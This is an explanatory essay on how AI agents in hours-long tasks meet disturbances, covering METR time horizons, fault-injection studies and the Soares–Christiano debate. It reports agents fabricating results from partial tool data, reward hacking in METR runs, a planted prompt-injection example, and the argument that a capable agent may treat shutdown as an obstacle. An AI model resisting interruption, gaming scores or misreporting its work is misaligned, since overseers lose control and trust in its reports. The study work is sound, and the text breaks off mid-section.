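# Disturbances in hours-long and days-long AI agent tasks, and which of them success depends on absorbing

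## Five kinds of disturbance and a test for what success depends on

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model reads the request and the record so far, chooses an action such as running a program, opening a web page or editing a file, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it reports that it has finished or something stops it. Software called a harness runs the tools, manages how much of the record the model reads at each step, and schedules checks and retries. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the end. Some runs now last hours, and a few last days.

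Longer runs contain more unplanned events. Tools fail, the agent builds on an earlier mistake, the user changes their mind, a file contains something false, or someone tells the agent to stop. In the debate over what kind of system can do long tasks, one side argues that only a system that keeps returning to its target despite every obstacle will finish them, and that such a system will treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle. Whether this is right depends on which events occur in long tasks and how the agent should respond to each.

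### Why a long task is more than a list of steps

In a long task, a failed step usually affects the steps after it, because they build on its results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks why an agent that can do a day's work cannot complete a two-day task by doing a day's work twice. He answers that an agent with a 50% chance of getting through each day's work has a 25% chance of getting through both days.

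The same multiplication applies to small steps. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and the agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each. If every slip is fatal, 37% of runs succeed. At the same slip rate, 61% succeed if the agent notices and repairs half of its slips, and 90% succeed if it repairs nine in ten. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the outcome of a long task depends more on how well the loop detects failures and recovers from them than on the model's quality at each step. They may be right, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet run a controlled comparison that separates the model's contribution from the harness's.

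To recover, an agent has to know its state, meaning what it has done, what it has decided, and what the user has ruled out. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness shortens older parts of the record or moves them into files, and details can be lost. A larger reading window does not by itself solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business through more than 20 million tokens (word fragments) of interaction. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear connection with the reading window filling up.

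### Five kinds, sorted by origin

A disturbance, also called a "perturbation" in the literature, is an event during a run that would spoil the outcome if the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Difficulty alone does not count, because it is not an event. For example, a proof that is too hard for the model is too hard from the start of the run.

A charity's treasurer might ask an agent to match a year of bank payments to the list of donors, write a summary, and send each donor a thank-you letter. Disturbances to the run can come from five sources.

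- Tools and environment: the bank's website returns the first hundred payments for March and leaves out the other forty.
- The agent's own earlier results: in the first hour the agent merged two donors who share a surname, and every total since then contains the error.
- The user's changed request: halfway through, the treasurer writes that the summary should follow the financial year, which ends in June.
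- Irrelevant, false or hostile inputs: a payer has typed into the reference field of a transfer an instruction to send the donor list to an outside address.
- Human interruption: the treasurer tells the agent to send no more letters until the board has met.

The trick in the reference field is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. Here "carrying on as if nothing had happened" means trusting the planted text as much as everything else in the conversation. An out-of-date address list can spoil the letters in a similar way without anyone intending harm.

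A disturbance with one origin can later appear to have another. If the agent copies the short March list into its notes, an hour later the website's failure will look like one of the agent's own results, and the original error may no longer be visible.

### Absorbing, updating, yielding

An agent absorbs a disturbance when it deals with it and still reaches the outcome originally asked for, as when it notices that March seems to have too few payments and fetches the missing ones. It updates when it changes the outcome it pursues because the user has changed the request. An agent that keeps producing calendar-year figures after the treasurer's message fails the task because it is still pursuing the original outcome. An agent yields when it stops, waits or hands over because a person has told it to. It handles a disturbance if its response, whichever of the three it is, lets the run still succeed.

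A disturbance's origin is a good but imperfect guide to the right response. For example, the bank might charge a fee for older statements. This obstacle comes from the environment, and an agent intent on finishing would pay. But if the treasurer said at the start to ask before spending money, the agent should stop and ask.

"Succeeds" also has two meanings. Measured success is what a test's grader counts as success, and intended success is what the user wanted, including the limits the user set. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software and automatic tests judge the repairs, Chen and colleagues cite one study that found passing repairs to behave differently from the human-written one in nearly 30% of cases. A different repair can still be a good one, so the figure does not measure failure directly. More direct evidence comes from a second study in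 their survey, which attributed 31% of the successful repairs to tests too weak to check them. Measured success can also understate what agents can do. On a benchmark for agents that operate Android phones, ambiguities and factual errors in the test itself kept the best scores near 60%.

The two senses of success differ most when a run is interrupted. A run that stops when the treasurer tells it to is a success in the intended sense, even if half the letters are never sent. A grader that counts letters would fail that run and pass one that ignored her.

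### The test

Ord's proposal about how success declines with length gives a starting point. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like the undecayed share of a radioactive sample, and the agent has a half-life. Splitting Ord's single failure rate by kind of disturbance gives

S(T) = S₀ · exp(−T · Σₖ λₖ(1 − hₖ)cₖ)

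S(T) is the chance that a run of T hours succeeds, and S₀ is the chance that it would succeed without disturbances. For each kind of disturbance k, λₖ is the hourly rate of such disturbances, hₖ is the chance that the agent or its harness handles one, and cₖ is the chance that an unhandled one ruins the run. Usually cₖ is below 1, because work with a flaw, such as one misspelt name among four hundred letters, may still be good enough.

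The formula counts only fatal disturbances. Of the λ disturbances that arrive each hour, a share 1 − h go unhandled, and a share c of those are fatal. Fatal disturbances therefore arrive at a rate of λ(1 − h)c per hour, and the expected number in a run of T hours is λ(1 − h)cT. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability that none occur is e^(−λ(1 − h)cT). A run succeeds only if no fatal disturbance of any kind occurs, so the probabilities for the separate kinds multiply and the terms in the exponent add.

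An invented example with a single kind of disturbance shows the size of the effect. It sets S₀ = 1, λ = 2 and c = 0.5, so a disturbance arrives every half hour on average, and half of them would be fatal if the agent did not absorb them.

| Share handled (h) | Fatal disturbances per hour | Success at 8 hours | Success at 24 hours | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03% | practically 0 | 42 minutes |
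| 0.80 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 3.5 hours |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 67% | 30% | 14 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% | 79% | 69 hours |

Going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the fatal disturbances and makes the half-life five times as long, though over a ten-minute task the improvement would be small.

The test comes from the row for h = 0, which describes an agent that does nothing about the disturbances it meets. The exponent in that row is λcT, so success depends on handling kind k only if λₖ·cₖ·T is large. When this product is 0.1, an agent that never handles kind k fails about one in ten of the runs it would otherwise have completed. At 1 it fails 63%, and at 3 it fails 95%. A planted instruction that turns up once in a thousand hours therefore hardly affects the success rate of eight-hour runs, even if every agent falls for it. It may still matter a great deal, because leaking a donor list does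 harm that the success rate doesn't measure.

The disturbances that cause the most failures are not always the ones that success most depends on handling. In the example, an agent that handles 99% of disturbances loses only 8% of its eight-hour runs to them. Suppose a second kind also arrives once in fifty hours and always ends the run because the agent never handles it. This kind causes 15% of eight-hour runs to fail, nearly twice as many. Success still depends far more on handling the first kind, because without that skill the agent would finish almost nothing. Someone reading only the failed runs might miss this and conclude that the first kind is unimportant.

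λ also depends on the test, and c on how success is defined. In a test where no user speaks after the first message, λ = 0 for changed requests and interruptions, so good scores cannot depend on updating or yielding. If an agent keeps posting letters after the treasurer tells it to stop, c is close to 1 if success means doing what she wanted and 0 if it means the number of letters sent. A large λcT shows that some response is necessary, but not that the response has to be absorption.

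### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that rates stay constant during a run and that disturbances are independent. It also treats S₀ as equal for long and short tasks, which favors long ones. Ord measures T in the hours a human would need for the task. This suits tool failures reasonably well, since more work means more tool calls, but interruptions probably depend more on clock time and on how closely people are watching.

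Ord found his constant rate in data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR had run agents on 170 tasks and timed humans on them. If the rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test.

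Gus Hamilton ran the first such test, and the result went against Ord. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose extra "shape" parameter equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The shape was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, so both seemed to fail less often per hour as they got further into a task, with a steeper drop for humans.

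Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion does not follow from the curves, because tasks of the same length differ in how quickly agents fail at them. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, its success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would reduce that to 6% at eight hours, but the agent succeeds 25% of the time, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The failure rate appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that no curve of the types that METR and Hamilton fitted can rule out a rate that rises within tasks, however good the data.

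Running the same task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the matching length is less than double, and if it falls, more than double. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs, and the results for the five frontier models in the older version of the test suite suggested a rising rate. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued. The apparent rise may also occur only because human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

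A more direct test is to vary the length of generated tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 recorded runs to compare three possible shapes of decline. A constant proportional loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold, with strong models staying near perfect up to some critical length and then dropping. Chen and colleagues, looking across the field, call independent compounding of errors "a useful null model" but no more than that, partly because the vending-machine runs tended to go either well or very badly.

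So the formula predicts a particular agent's success rate at forty hours poorly, but the test built on it is more robust. If rates drift during a run, the expected number of disturbances replaces λT and the rest still holds. If some runs meet many more disturbances than others, average success will be higher than the formula gives for the average rate, because runs with few disturbances tend to succeed. Chains of disturbances are a bigger problem. When the short March list becomes an error in the agent's notes, the two kinds of disturbance are no longer independent, and the c of the tool failure has to include the harm it does later through the notes.

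### A claim about obstacles

The reason for sorting disturbances comes from an argument made in November 2023 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. People had been remarking that language models did not seem to want anything, and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that the models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He argued that the world is large and surprising and keeps upsetting plans, so the way to hit a distant target is probably to become something that clears away whatever is blocking it and then turns back "towards some particular target". A system that went after something new at each obstacle would not reliably reach the target.

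Soares uses "want" in what he calls the behaviorist sense, meaning that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree. He calls the point vague and almost tautological. He also supported it in an earlier exchange by arguing that reality is too chaotic to plan in advance for every surprise, so something has to keep reasoning about the target as events come in.

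Soares's second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument, is that the target a system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends, as the invention of birth control showed. Based on both claims, he warns that a sufficiently capable system of this kind would be very good at removing obstacles in general, and that when people try to shut it down, "that's just another obstacle".

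Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that agents built on language models already turn back to a target when obstacles appear. If someone asks one how to achieve X in a given situation, it will propose methods that take the obstacles into account, and if it is connected to tools, it will often achieve X. But it will do the same for Y if someone asks for Y. If that is all "wanting" means, people can control what the system wants by changing its prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous rely on people being unable to control what a system wants and unable to test for it, and Christiano thought the post shifted from the harmless meaning of "wanting" to the dangerous one. He too expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. His candidate for what they would want is reward, or something that reliably goes with reward in training. He links this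 tendency to general competence and sees no compelling argument for a special link with long tasks.

Other commenters narrowed the disagreement but did not resolve it. One, who sided with Soares, agreed that the danger depends on people failing to notice and control what a system wants, but preferred to treat that failure as a separate question from the definition of wanting. Another imagined training an agent for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The resulting system might accomplish the project while aiming only at actions that the rater would approve of, hour by hour. The long-term target would then be in the prompt and in the people doing the rating. A review posted beneath the essay added that a system can pursue a long-term goal and also care about acting with integrity, and that integrity may take priority when the two conflict.

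Neither Soares nor Christiano says which obstacles he has in mind. Soares's examples include a prey animal that hunters have driven to extinction and a person reaching for the off switch. After the extinction, success requires absorbing the loss by finding another way to eat. When a person reaches for the off switch, intended success requires yielding, and a test that never interrupts its agents cannot show whether they would yield. Soares's warning depends on the agent treating both kinds of obstacle alike, because otherwise practice at the first would not lead to resistance at the second. Christiano's reply also needs a further step, because a user's ability to choose any target at the start does not guarantee that the agent will give up that target when the user sends a correction six hours into a run.

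Christiano and Soares disagree partly about whether an agent's h for tool failures and its own mistakes rises together with its h for changed requests and interruptions. If Christiano is right, the same responsiveness to the prompt should produce both. If Soares is right, the first could rise while the second lags. His warning concerns systems far more capable than those of 2023, so a present-day agent that yields politely would not refute it. Attempts to measure such traits are at an early stage. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, treats persistence and adaptability as separate abilities that long tasks may draw on, and presents short artificial tests of each. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so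 this correlation cannot show that adaptability is what makes agents succeed at long tasks, let alone whether an agent that adapts to a broken tool will also adapt to a user who has changed her mind.

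## What METR's hours-long test tasks contain and leave out

METR's time horizon is the usual single measure of how well AI agents do long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has risen from a few minutes for the models of early 2023 to many hours in 2026. In the dispute between Soares and Christiano, that rise is evidence only about the kinds of disturbance that METR's tasks contain, because models cannot have scored higher by handling kinds that never occur in the tests.

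### From human working times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each agent then makes several independent runs at each task (six in METR's current procedure), and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method and fitted this curve to each agent's results:

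p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p = 0.5), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which p = 0.8, is h · 4^(−1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

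A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take on a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The people METR times start each task knowing little about the project, so an experienced employee could need much less than two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

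### What an eight-hour task looks like

Most of the longer tasks in the original suite of 170 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

In one eight-hour HCAST task, the agent receives a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. It has to make the program about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics processor, without breaking any existing features. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to find the model size and number of training steps that produce the best language model with a fixed amount of computation. It may only try training runs that use less than a fiftieth of that amount, so it has to extrapolate from small experiments. Its score depends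 on how well its chosen settings perform in the full-size run and how accurately it predicted the result.

In both tasks a program computes the score, and the agent either starts with what it needs or can find it while working. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

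### Which of the five kinds occur

| Kind of disturbance | In METR's tasks | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and environment | Rare | A system that changes while the agent works |
| The agent's own earlier results | Common | Faulty code or a wrong guess that later work builds on |
| The user's changed request | Absent | None |
| Irrelevant, false or hostile inputs | Rare | A misleading name, an opponent's program |
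| Human interruption | Absent | None, though some tasks set limits at the start |

Long debugging work consists of dealing with the agent's own mistakes. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place, tried several patches that introduced formatting errors and duplicate functions, and finally rewrote the whole file. It still reached the original outcome, so it absorbed its mistakes. Weaker models often could not. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's.

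A single mistake is enough to fail only a few of the tasks, so an agent that notices one usually has time to fix it. The main exception in HCAST is submitting an answer too early. In half of its failures, o1 gave up partway and submitted either nonsense or something it had not checked, while GPT-4 did so in a quarter of its failures. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so this doesn't necessarily mean it was less persistent than GPT-4.

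**Tool and environment failures** are rare partly by design and partly because METR removes them. In most tasks, the environment changes only when the agent acts on it. Error messages are common, but the agent often causes them by guessing, as when it invents addresses for a software service and opens the manual only after the service rejects them. When the infrastructure that runs the tasks breaks, METR restarts the affected runs. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but an agent at work gets no such restart, and the time horizon gives little evidence about how it would cope with these failures.

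**False or hostile inputs** appear in a few tasks, sometimes by accident. Five of the original tasks ask for code that can withstand an adversary, but the adversary attacks the code rather than the agent, and METR's account of its suite mentions no prompt injection. An accidental case came up when Kwa and colleagues tried to make a document search harder. The original question asked about "the AR report", but the file name used "ARA report". The agent, o1, often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. In the version meant to be harder, the question didn't name the report, and the file and folder names were meaningless. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because it searched more widely. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were only about a hundred runs.

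**Changed requests and interruptions** do not occur in these tasks. METR fixes each task's instructions, starting files and scoring program before the run begins. Kwa and colleagues list the lack of any cooperation with people as one of the suite's limitations. Interruptions may have affected the human data, though. METR discarded people's failed attempts partly because some people had given up for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom.

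Some tasks test whether an agent respects limits a person set in advance. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions in the software library the agent must use, and models sometimes used them indirectly in a way the scoring program could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged the effect on their results negligible. METR now searches runs for reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting the scoring, and has several people review the suspicious ones. This review brings measured success closer to intended success, but obeying a written rule is a different test from stopping when someone sends a message in the fourth hour.

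### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than real work and tried to measure how much this mattered. They listed 16 factors that they expected to make real tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of factors became the task's messiness score.

A few factors describe disturbances, such as whether the environment changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing. Another covers cases where the agent might blame itself for outside events, such as a computer system that occasionally slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention. Other factors affect how much damage a mistake does or how easily the agent can notice it: whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the agent can get back to the starting state, and whether it can check its answer. Some,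 such as an unfamiliar situation, make a task hard from the beginning. None of the 16 covers a user who changes the request or a person who interrupts.

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how far success rates departed from that prediction. This linear relationship cannot hold far outside the data, because going from the average score to 12 would subtract 71 points and put many predicted success rates below zero.

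The size of the effect is also uncertain within the data. Kwa and colleagues point out that the factors were ones that seemed to trouble the models of the time, so they probably overstate the effect for models released much earlier or later. The trend is more reassuring for METR, because success rates rose at the same pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. But both groups came from the same suite, so this comparison cannot show how agents would do when requests change.

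### What a rising horizon is evidence for

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools. The fall in repeated failed actions supports the part about mistakes. Soares would expect this, since he argued that long tasks demand a system that gets past obstacles and returns to its target. But it supports only the first half of his argument. Two agents that repair their own errors equally well would get the same horizon even if one would drop its target as soon as the user asked and the other never would, because no user in METR's tasks asks.

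The result supports Christiano's view no more than Soares's. The agents took their targets from the instructions, as Christiano would expect, but none of them had to give up a target.

### Ord's constant failure rate and the data that do not fit

If an agent's own mistakes are the main disturbance in these tasks, the horizon curves might show how often fatal mistakes occur. Ord tried to estimate this by assuming that agents fail at a constant rate and that failing any part of a task fails the whole. With one adjustable parameter to METR's two, his curve fitted the six agents he plotted about as well. He took this as indirect evidence that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

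Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a 90% success rate falls to 81%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 90% horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes.

Several findings do not fit:

- Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and a constant rate would make them only about 3 times shorter.
- People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant rate would give them 6% at 12 hours, but they still managed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, or that the curve mixes people of different ability. The human data are also poor evidence, because METR's payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving to another task.
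- Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If risk grew in proportion to human time, it would be 15 times as high at the upper end.

A single accident rate fits the results of repeated runs on the same task even less well. If GPT-5 failed through accidents that were equally likely in every task of a given length, each run at its 50% horizon would be a coin toss, and six runs would all end the same way only 3% of the time. METR reports that on tasks near that horizon GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More generally, Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one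 task were unanimous, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Much of the failure near the horizon therefore seems to depend on the particular task. Some of these tasks may be beyond the model's ability, while others may contain a disturbance that defeats it in every run, and success rates alone cannot separate the two.

Newer models do not follow the constant rate closely either. In Zhao's fits to METR's current suite, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten frontier models, whereas a constant rate would make it nearly a third. Hamilton (2026), whose fits led Ord to change his mind, compared his Weibull curve with METR's and found that each fitted seven models better than the other did. The two curves are similar for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth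 of that on METR's, and that the data do not show which is right. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, typical of the models Hamilton fitted, the 14 minutes in the example above would shrink to about 50 seconds.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, particularly puzzled Ord. Because it had an excellent 50% horizon and a mediocre 80% one, he expected a more human-like decline, but its fitted shape was much like that of other models.

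### The 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the agent often fails, and the suite had few of those left for the best models.

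METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks test judgment where no program can check the answer. As described, they do not test how an agent responds when someone changes the request or tells it to stop.

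Other hours-long tests leave out much the same things. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models three hours for each of 77 tasks, with a single written instruction and automatic scoring. Unlike METR's harness, its harness checks the work when an agent submits it and sends the agent back if the work is incomplete. The fastest models often submitted long before they were done. An early submission would end a run in METR's HCAST tasks, but an agent can recover from it here, so how many runs fail this way depends on the harness as well as the model.

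It is harder to tell whether the missing disturbances matter in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with mechanical scoring select for clear-cut tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, which show the 80% horizon growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Changed requests and interruptions could explain some of that gap, but so could vague success criteria or an agent's ignorance of the project's history.

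## Tool failures injected on purpose

Tools rarely fail in METR's tests, so other researchers break them deliberately. In this method, called fault injection, software between the agent and its tools alters what a tool returns at a known point in the run, and the researchers record what the agent does next. These experiments can show how often agents handle a fault and how often an unhandled one spoils the outcome, but not how common faults are in real work (the λ of the formula), because the researchers decide how often faults occur.

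A tool can fail loudly, by returning an explicit error such as a timeout, or silently, by returning a plausible result that is wrong or incomplete, such as a bank's list of March payments that stops after the first hundred. Altering a tool's description is a separate kind of disturbance, because the description is false but the tool itself may still work.

### Nine faults in a sandbox

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 30 short tasks. For every run, their software creates a new folder on a real computer and fills it with files, small databases and scripts, while a local web server answers requests with prepared data. The agent has eight tools, including ones that read files, query databases and run a limited set of shell commands. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from 2 to 7, depending on the task's difficulty. Each task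 has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first tool fails. The researchers choose in advance which call will fail, and the fault occurs the first time the agent makes that call.

Three of the nine faults are transient: a timeout, a network error and a locked database. Each retry has a 50% chance of working, so two retries clear the fault 75% of the time. The other six are persistent. Repeating the call returns the same error or more damaged data, so the agent has to use another tool, find the data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable.

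The agents ran on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, on DeepSeek-V4 and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limit of 20 steps. Each attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, which gave 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model then compared each final answer with the truth and put the run in one of three groups:

- Correct: the agent gives the right result, by whatever route.
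- Fabricated: the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value as fact.
- Honest failure: the agent reports that the data are unavailable, states no result, or never answers.

The name of the third outcome is too favorable for agents that simply ran out of steps, but the grouping is reliable. Two judge models agreed on 94% of runs when sorting them by the three outcomes, compared with only 67% when sorting them by type of behavior, such as retry loops or drifting from the goal.

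| Fault | Can a retry clear it? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script exits with an error | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
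| Not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. The rate is probably higher for data that were actually damaged, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the result contained nothing to damage (for instance, it had only a single row). Denied permission mostly led to honest failure. The file's owner may want that outcome, since a permission setting can be a person's decision about what the agent may touch.

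With six of the nine faults, agents got between 55% and 60% of runs correct, whether or not a retry could clear the fault. They might do about as well with working tools. Kaynar and colleagues ran each agent 90 times without faults as a baseline but do not report how many of those runs succeeded, so we cannot tell from their results how much a timeout reduces the success rate.

They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model for whether an agent fabricates. The evidence for this is modest, since fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Most of the variation presumably comes from the task and chance. Models with similar accuracy can also fabricate at different rates. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of faulted runs and fabricated in 5.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% and fabricated in 19.0%.

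### How half a table became a total

In one run, an agent had to report total revenue, but the tool it used to read the sales records returned half of the rows, with no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was 48,750.

"Fabricated" is slightly misleading here, because every row the agent used was real and it summed them correctly. Only its claim to have covered all the rows was false. Rereading the records the same way would not have helped, because this fault is persistent. The agent would have needed a reason to doubt the result and another way to check it, such as a row count.

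Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without flagging a problem or trying again, and builds its answer on them. Their retry data count against a rival explanation, that agents make things up under pressure after many failed retries. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. But runs with partial data weaken this comparison, because partial data never produce a visible failure, so all these runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

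A second experiment tests the explanation better because it kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, in 19.8% when the result was valid but empty, and in 16.0% when the tool refused the request. The pattern held for all four agents, though the smaller Llama fabricated only slightly more often with partial data (37%) than after a refusal (33%).

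### What a checking monitor catches

The same researchers then added a monitor, made up of a stronger model and ordinary code, to the harness. Once an error appears in the run, the model reviews each later step and can send a correction, for example when the agent keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the answer's main values appear anywhere in the tools' output. If the task asks for a sum, count or average, the code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved. If a check fails, the answer goes back to the agent for one revision.

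The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved the most. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

The monitor would probably have missed the false revenue total. No error appeared to trigger it during the run, and recomputing the sum from the same half of the rows gives 32,000 again. Across all runs with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. An instruction never to report a value that did not come from a tool had no effect on these runs, which makes sense because the rows did come from a tool.

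Reasoning before each action helped more. When the researchers removed it, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. The 24 tasks come from a public benchmark of simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel booking service and a car's controls. Each task is a series of scripted user requests, typically five. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, in which only one model reasons at length before acting.

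Across 1,920 trials, Kraishan either left the tools alone or injected one of four faults:

- The call times out.
- A tool disappears from the list the agent can use.
- A tool rejects the call because a parameter has a new name.
- The call succeeds but returns a corrupted value. A number may be off by 20 to 60%, or an item may be missing from a list.

The first three faults are loud and the last is silent. Each fault fired once, usually early in the run. In 226 trials the agent never made a call that could trigger the fault, and Kraishan excluded those trials.

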